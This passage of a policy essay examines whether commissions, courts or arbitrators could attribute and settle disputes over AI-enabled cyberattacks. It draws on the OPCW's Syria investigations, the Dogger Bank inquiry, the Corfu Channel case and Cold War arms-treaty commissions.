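Excluding governments would make the consortium more open, but it would also lose the evidence most likely to show whether a state was responsible. The experts could trace an attack to a set of servers, and perhaps to a person, but no further. Companies might not look neutral either. RAND's suggested members included Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei. A finding that all four signed would be hard to dismiss, but the United States has since banned sales of Kaspersky's software and would be unlikely to accept a finding that depended on the company's analysis.

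None of these plans has won governments' backing. The states with the best intelligence would give up control over when to accuse a rival, and they also run many of the operations that a competent investigator might expose. Weaker states would gain more, but they have little evidence to contribute. American and Chinese scholars writing for the Carnegie Endowment found that their two countries disagree about accountability in cyberspace and how to settle disputes, which makes a joint body even harder to create.

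Governments have instead tried to make accusations more convincing by issuing them together. In August 2025 security agencies from the United States, Spain and other countries blamed Chinese state-sponsored hackers for a worldwide campaign of intrusions known as Salt Typhoon, and named three entities. A joint statement is stronger if each agency has checked the evidence independently, but outsiders can't tell whether they have. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025) accused the United States of recruiting its friends to spread disinformation.

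### How investigators attributed chemical attacks in Syria

Governments have created a neutral investigator for chemical weapons, over the objections of the accused state and its most powerful ally. From 2015, a joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017. OPCW fact-finders could still establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but they had no mandate to identify who.

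In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. The decision needed a two-thirds majority, and no member has a veto. The new Investigation and Identification Team started work a year later. Russia argued that the OPCW had exceeded its powers and that only the Security Council could assign blame, and it has rejected the team's findings ever since.

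For example, the team's fifth report (OPCW, 2026) covers a chlorine attack on the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples, and had laboratories examine corrosion on the gas cylinder. It used the chemical evidence to test whether someone had staged the scene. It concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter from Hama airbase had dropped the cylinder, injuring 35 people it could name and affecting dozens more.

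The standard of proof was "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is common in international fact-finding and lower than a criminal court would require. The team establishes the facts, and others decide the consequences. It cannot compel anyone to provide evidence, convict an individual or make a final ruling that a state broke the Chemical Weapons Convention.

SNHR, a Syrian human-rights organisation, reported that by January 2026 the team had issued five reports and attributed six attacks to Assad's forces. The team also attributed a 2015 attack at Marea to Islamic State, which makes it harder to argue that it existed only to blame the Syrian government. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018* reported that the Assad government called the finding about Saraqib "fabricated". Syria first cooperated with one of the team's investigations after Assad fled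 in December 2024.

The Syrian case supports the sceptics' fourth premise, that nobody can attribute an incident in a way the accused will accept, but it also shows that other governments can act without the accused's agreement. In April 2021, a year after the team's first report, the OPCW's members voted to suspend Syria's voting rights. Because the team's finding was neutral, they could act on it without having to trust American or British intelligence. The penalty was mild, though, and Russia continued to protect Syria in the Security Council.

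A similar team for cyber operations would face extra difficulties. There is no cyber equivalent of the OPCW, so states would first need an organisation whose members could vote to create the team. The team would also be slow. The Kafr Zeita report appeared more than nine years after the attack, so a government deciding how to respond to a blackout would have to act before the team reported. Much of the evidence would belong to private companies, which might need their government's permission to share it with foreigners.

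Evidence would also disappear faster. The OPCW had kept the Kafr Zeita cylinder in its own stores since April 2017, and the cylinder's surface still held useful traces when laboratories tested it years later. Rented servers and their logs may be gone within weeks. Even before states agree on who should investigate, they could have victims and AI developers copy their logs as soon as they discover an attack and file hashes of the copies with a neutral body.

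## Whether courts or arbitrators could settle a dispute

Suppose the logs survive, and investigators trace the attack on A's power grid to B's cyber command. B replies that an officer approved the attack, so it has kept its promise. A third party could settle this dispute only under four conditions:

- Consent: both states have accepted the third party's authority, either in an earlier treaty or for this one case.
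- An agreed rule: both accept that the rule binds them, and roughly what it means.
- Evidence: the third party can examine what each side holds, including secrets.
- A reason to obey: the loser expects to do worse by defying the ruling than by accepting it.

States have several kinds of body to choose from, and some of them do not judge at all.

| Body | Members | Result | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
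| Arbitral tribunal | People the parties choose | A ruling on law and facts | Yes |
| International Court of Justice | 15 judges elected at the UN | A ruling on law and facts | Yes |
| Commission of inquiry | People the parties choose, often technical experts | Findings of fact | Usually not |
| Consultative commission | Officials of the treaty's members | Explanations, and sometimes a joint decision | Only what both sides accept |

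### The Dogger Bank inquiry

In October 1904, during its war with Japan, Russia sent its Baltic fleet to the Pacific. *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (Choate, 1905) contains the official account of what happened next. Russian agents had warned the commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, that torpedo boats might attack him on the way, and he could not check their reports. On the evening of 21 October, a transport that had fallen behind with engine trouble fired on a Swedish ship and some unidentified vessels. It then telegraphed that it was "attacked on all sides by torpedo boats". Rozhestvensky calculated that these boats could reach his ships at about one in the morning.

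At about that time the Russian admiral's division came upon some thirty trawlers from Hull, fishing on the Dogger Bank in the North Sea with their lights on. The fishermen sent up a green rocket, their routine signal for the direction of trawling, which put the Russian officers on their guard. Lookouts saw what they thought was an unlit vessel approaching, and in the searchlight they took it for a torpedo boat. The admiral ordered his ships to fire. When the searchlight picked out a trawler, he signalled them to spare the trawlers, but the lookouts had already spotted a second suspicious shape. In ten to twelve minutes the Russians killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one boat and damaged five. They also hit one of their own cruisers. Another Russian division had passed the same boats earlier, illuminated them, seen that they were harmless and sailed on.

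Britain prepared its Home Fleet for action, and its warships shadowed the Russians. According to British Sea Fishing's *The Dogger Bank Incident*, the threat of war receded after Russia put the officers it thought responsible ashore in Spain and agreed to an inquiry. The Permanent Court of Arbitration records that France had suggested the inquiry, under a procedure in the 1899 Hague Convention. On 25 November Britain and Russia signed an agreement that set up a commission of British, Russian, American, French and Austrian admirals. According to Papers Past's *The Dogger Bank Atrocity*, the commission's task included reporting on the degree of blame.

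The commission reported on 26 February 1905, four months after the shooting. A majority found that no torpedo boats had been among or near the trawlers, that opening fire was "not justifiable", and that the admiral was responsible. The Russian member disagreed. The commissioners added that their findings did not discredit the admiral's military qualities or his humanity. One London newspaper called the report "political, not judicial", and another said that England had won on the facts and Russia on the conclusions (Papers Past's *The Russian Outrage*). Before the report appeared, Russia's agents had denied that the admiral was to blame but offered to compensate the victims. Russia paid £65,000, the prime minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1906), and the two governments shared the cost of the commission.

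This dispute was easier to settle than most because everyone knew whose ships had fired, and neither government claimed a right to shoot at fishermen. Russia was already losing one war and could not sustain another. France was Russia's ally and had settled its own quarrels with Britain that April. The commission could also leave some questions unanswered, and it said it lacked the information to determine what the ships had been aiming at or why they kept firing to port.

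Such inquiries are rare. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists five between 1905 and 1962. One concerned an attack that the accused state denied. In 1916 a torpedo sank the Dutch steamer *Tubantia*, and fragments found in the ship's lifeboats showed that the torpedo was German. Germany said it had fired that torpedo at a British warship ten days earlier. In 1922 the commission found that a German submarine had sunk the steamer, but could not say whether the submarine's commander had done so knowingly or by mistake.

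### If the lookout were an AI system

Much of what went wrong on the Dogger Bank could also happen with an AI system, which might act on an unverified warning, a false report from another unit, or a poor image. If an attack came from ahead, standing orders let the Russian officers open fire without asking first. Most of the commissioners thought these orders reasonable in wartime.

Suppose B's naval drone sinks one of A's fishing boats after classifying it as an attack craft. A commission could examine the drone's recordings, its settings and the orders given to the unit that launched it. The commission would not need to explain why the model misclassified the boat. If it found that B's drone had fired and that no attacker was present, B could express regret and pay compensation, as Russia did, without conceding that it had broken the law.

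However, the same model may be running on a thousand other drones, all liable to make the same mistake. A would want B to pay compensation and correct the model, and would want to check the correction. B would also have to show the commission the conditions under which its software fires, and an enemy who learned them could evade the drones or provoke them into firing.

A cyber operation would be a harder case because B might not admit that the system was its own. The attack on Hugging Face was settled quickly because OpenAI came forward. A cyber command that had lost control of an agent could keep quiet unless someone proved the agent was its own.

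### What the Corfu Channel judges accepted as proof

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and at least 44 sailors died. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, and Albania disputed the court's authority. The court rejected the objection in March 1948. The same day, the two governments agreed to ask the court whether Albania was responsible for the explosions and whether Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty. The second question gave Albania something to gain from the case.

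Britain's most serious charge was that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, said he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers. In *The Corfu Channel Case* (International Court of Justice, 1949), the judges held that his account of the loading did not prove where the mines had gone. They treated what he had heard from others as mere allegation, and said that a charge of "such exceptional gravity" required more certainty.

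Britain also argued that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. On this claim, the court allowed the victim to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because a victim often cannot get direct proof from inside another state's territory. The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt", and Albania's control of the territory was not enough to prove that it knew.

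The court appointed naval experts from Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands. They estimated that laying the mines had taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. They sent a blacked-out boat past an Albanian lookout post on a moonless night, and observers there could see and hear it. Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired on passing ships. It had also protested about Britain sweeping the mines, but not about the mines themselves. The court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

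If an attack on A came through servers in B, a court following this reasoning would not assume that B knew. A would need to show more, for example, that B monitored those servers closely or that the intruder had used them for weeks. If an AI agent finished the attack in a few hours, anyone watching would have less time to notice it, so it would be harder to infer that B knew.

The court asked Britain for the XCU naval orders, which might have shown whether the warships were there to spy on Albania's coastal defences. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not discuss the orders. The judges drew no inference from the refusal and cleared Britain over the ships' passage by 14 votes to 2. If a cyber tribunal did the same, a state could withhold its logs without weakening its case.

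According to Just Security's *Will Victims of Cyber Attacks Soon Get Their Day in Court?*, the European Court of Human Rights counted Russia's failure to cooperate against it in recent cases where Russia controlled most of the evidence. An AI agreement could include a similar rule for missing logs. But Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022, so the court can no longer hear complaints about what Russia has done since.

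The judges unanimously found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the mines in November 1946 against Albania's wishes. Britain argued that somebody might otherwise remove the evidence, but the judges called this a "policy of force". They still relied on the mines in finding Albania responsible. If a victim hacked into B's servers to collect proof, a court might likewise rely on the proof but find the hacking unlawful.

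In December 1949 the court set the compensation at £843,947. Albania did not pay, and the two governments did not reach a settlement until 1992.

### Powerful states that stay away

Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in April 1984 over its support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. The United States had accepted the court's authority in advance in 1946. Three days before Nicaragua filed, the United States tried to exclude disputes with Central American states, but the court held that it was bound by its promise to give six months' notice. The United States then stopped taking part and withdrew its general acceptance. In June 1986 the court ruled against the United States on most points and said it owed compensation.

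Under the UN Charter, a state that wins a case at the International Court of Justice can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did this after winning its case against the United States, and in October 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua dropped its compensation claim in 1991, after a change of government. Of the Council's five permanent members, only Britain now accepts the court's jurisdiction in advance.

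China also refused to take part when the Philippines began a case against it in January 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. By joining the convention, China had accepted that arbitration could go ahead without it. In July 2016 the tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources in most of the South China Sea. China declared the award void, and its ships went on obstructing Philippine vessels. The tribunal also declined to rule on a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal because the convention lets states exclude disputes over military activities, as China had. Governments would probably want the same exclusion in any agreement on AI, and it could keep most disputes over military and cyber systems out of arbitration.

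*International Arbitration as a Tool for Peace*, published in the American Review of International Arbitration, is more hopeful. It says arbitration reduced tensions between Argentina and Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel and gave the two countries more time. That is generous, since Argentina rejected the award in January 1978 and almost went to war with Chile that December. Papal mediation eventually settled the dispute.

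States can design arbitration so that the parties have a reason to obey its rulings. In 1981 the United States and Iran, which had broken off relations over the hostage crisis, set up a joint tribunal in The Hague. They put $1 billion of frozen Iranian money into an account to pay Americans who won claims, and Iran promised to top it up. The tribunal decided thousands of claims. This is good evidence that enemies can accept binding arbitration, though the claims were mostly about money and contracts.

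Great powers have no comparable deposit at stake in an AI agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that they would face only minor material penalties for breaking one, so their main reason to comply would be their reputation. The paper adds that a good reputation is worth more to states that expect to keep gaining from trade.

### Commissions without a judge

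The United States and the Soviet Union usually left judges out of their arms treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty created a Standing Consultative Commission in which officials from both sides could raise doubts about compliance. After the Krasnoyarsk radar was discovered in 1983, the American representative on the commission told his Soviet counterpart that it broke the treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The treaty allowed large early-warning radars only at a country's edge, facing outwards. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

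The commission was poorly equipped to resolve this. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, writes that the Reagan administration had played down the commission's role and that public accusations of cheating made useful discussion harder. At least one Soviet government official accepted the American case, conceding in a December 1986 note, held by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inwards.

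At a review meeting in August 1988, the Soviet side still refused to dismantle the radar, and the United States said that new nuclear agreements would be "impossible" until it did (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). A Soviet official informally suggested running the radar together as a tracking station, but the American negotiator replied that it had to come down (US State Department, *Editorial Note*). The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in October 1989. He implied that the Soviet military had misled its own leaders, and said that dismantling the radar would open the way to a new arms treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989).

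A ruling in 1984 might have given Soviet civilians the facts sooner, but the country's leaders at the time would probably not have obeyed it. Later, the country had new leaders who wanted different things from Washington. Both sides were also able to wait because the radar was years from completion.

The INF Treaty had a similar body, the Special Verification Commission. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a land-based cruise missile beyond the 500-kilometre limit. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the matter. American officials say that Russia denied having such a missile until they published its name, the 9M729. Russia then said the missile's range was too short to break the treaty, and accused the United States of violating it too. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers and journalists a launcher and a missile canister, but a missile's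 range can't be determined by looking at its canister. The United States left the treaty that August.

Anyone with a good satellite could see where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced. But the case against the 9M729 missile relied on American intelligence about test flights, much of which the United States kept secret. Most disputes over AI would resemble the missile case. Independent experts with access to both sides' flight data might have established the missile's range, but neither government appointed any.

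*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a treaty that would speed up the consultative method. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If doubts remain, the complaint goes to an Executive Council that would at first consist only of the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft also allows a state with credible evidence of forbidden work on superintelligence to sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort. The council would review the attack afterwards, but in a dispute between the United States and China, no neutral judge would decide whether the attack was justified.

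### Taking an AI-enabled cyberattack to a tribunal

A victim state can sometimes rely on the other state's consent, given in a treaty unrelated to AI, to have disputes settled by a court or arbitrators. Just Security counts more than 300 treaties that send disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. For example, if hackers backed by one state crashed an airliner by breaking into air traffic control, the victim might sue under the Montreal Convention of 1971 on aviation safety. The case would decide whether the other state had failed to prosecute or extradite the hackers, not whether it had broken a promise to keep humans in control. States can also opt out of such clauses, as China did when it joined that convention.

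Experts still disagree about when a cyber operation counts as an attack under the law of war, according to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). Just Security notes that governments tend to call operations against them "malicious" or "irresponsible" instead of unlawful, partly to keep their own freedom to act. If the victim does not say that anyone broke the law, a court has no legal dispute to decide. A tribunal would also struggle with the Shenzhen pledge, which exists in several wordings and may not be legally binding.

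Britain and the United States once settled a dispute over what the law required by writing the rules for the tribunal themselves. Washington blamed Britain for letting the Confederacy obtain warships, including the *Alabama*, from British shipyards during the American Civil War. Britain denied that existing law had required it to stop them. In 1871 it agreed to let arbitrators judge its conduct by three rules set out in a new treaty. They ruled against Britain the next year, and it paid $15.5 million. Two governments could similarly define "human approval" before asking a court or arbitrators to apply it, though each would work out who was likely to win under each definition.

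Courts have some precedent for handling secret evidence. According to WorldCourts, the judges assessing compensation in the Corfu Channel case had two Dutch naval experts swear not to reveal outside the court any secrets they learned. Experts under the same oath could read an attacker's logs, or use a machine that reports only an agreed answer. An intelligence agency would be less willing to show them intercepts that identified its source.

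An AI agent's actions are hard to reproduce. Many models select their next steps partly at random, so the same instructions can produce different actions. The agent's behaviour also depends on the network it was attacking, which the victim has since repaired, and the developer may have replaced the model. If an agent shuts down a substation in 2 per cent of runs, twenty repetitions would have only a 33 per cent chance of showing this at least once, and a hundred would have an 87 per cent chance. Failing to reproduce the shutdown might therefore be weak evidence that the agent was not responsible, and reproducing it would show only that the agent could have done it. Logs made at the time are better evidence. States could agree to preserve a sealed copy of the model and its settings after any serious incident, so that experts could at least test the right version.

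Recent proposals mostly avoid compulsory judgment. Moynihan, Webb and Clooney explore litigation, arbitration and independent fact-finding as options for victims in *Legal Accountability for Malicious Cyber Operations*. Just Security describes ideas for a fact-finding body created by treaty, common standards of evidence, and a list of experts whom states could consult. Opinio Juris' *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism* (2026) suggests a voluntary review within the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity. To win support, the review would at first avoid deciding facts or attributing operations, although a state alleging a violation would most want it to do both.

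### Whether a finding of fact is enough

The sceptics' fifth premise is that no body is both trusted and empowered to judge disputes. This objection is strongest when a great power would have to obey a ruling on its own armed forces. It matters less if a non-binding finding can still make retaliation less likely. According to the Oxford Institute for Technology and Justice's *Accountability for Harmful Cyber Activities*, Moynihan and Webb argue that fact-finding is one of several methods that may help states calm cyber disputes.

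The Dogger Bank case supports them, although the danger of war had receded months before the admirals reported. The promise of an inquiry gave the British government something to offer the crowds protesting in Trafalgar Square, and gave both sides time. Governments that agree to an inquiry probably want to avoid war already, so the commission may be only part of the reason war was avoided. But leaders who want peace can still face pressure to retaliate, and an inquiry gives them a reason to wait.

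A finding can also increase that pressure. If experts concluded that B's officers had deliberately blacked out A's capital, A's government would find it harder to do nothing. B would foresee this, so it would be more likely to accept an inquiry after an accident than after an attack it had ordered. A could therefore treat a refusal as some evidence that B had ordered the attack, though an innocent state with secrets to protect might refuse too.

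An inquiry into an AI-enabled attack would have to start much faster than the one in 1904, which took a month to arrange. A and B could choose the experts in advance, agree to preserve their logs, and promise not to retaliate for a few days while the experts did their initial work. A would have to remain free to cut the connection and restore power during that time, because it could not reasonably be asked to leave the intruder in its grid.
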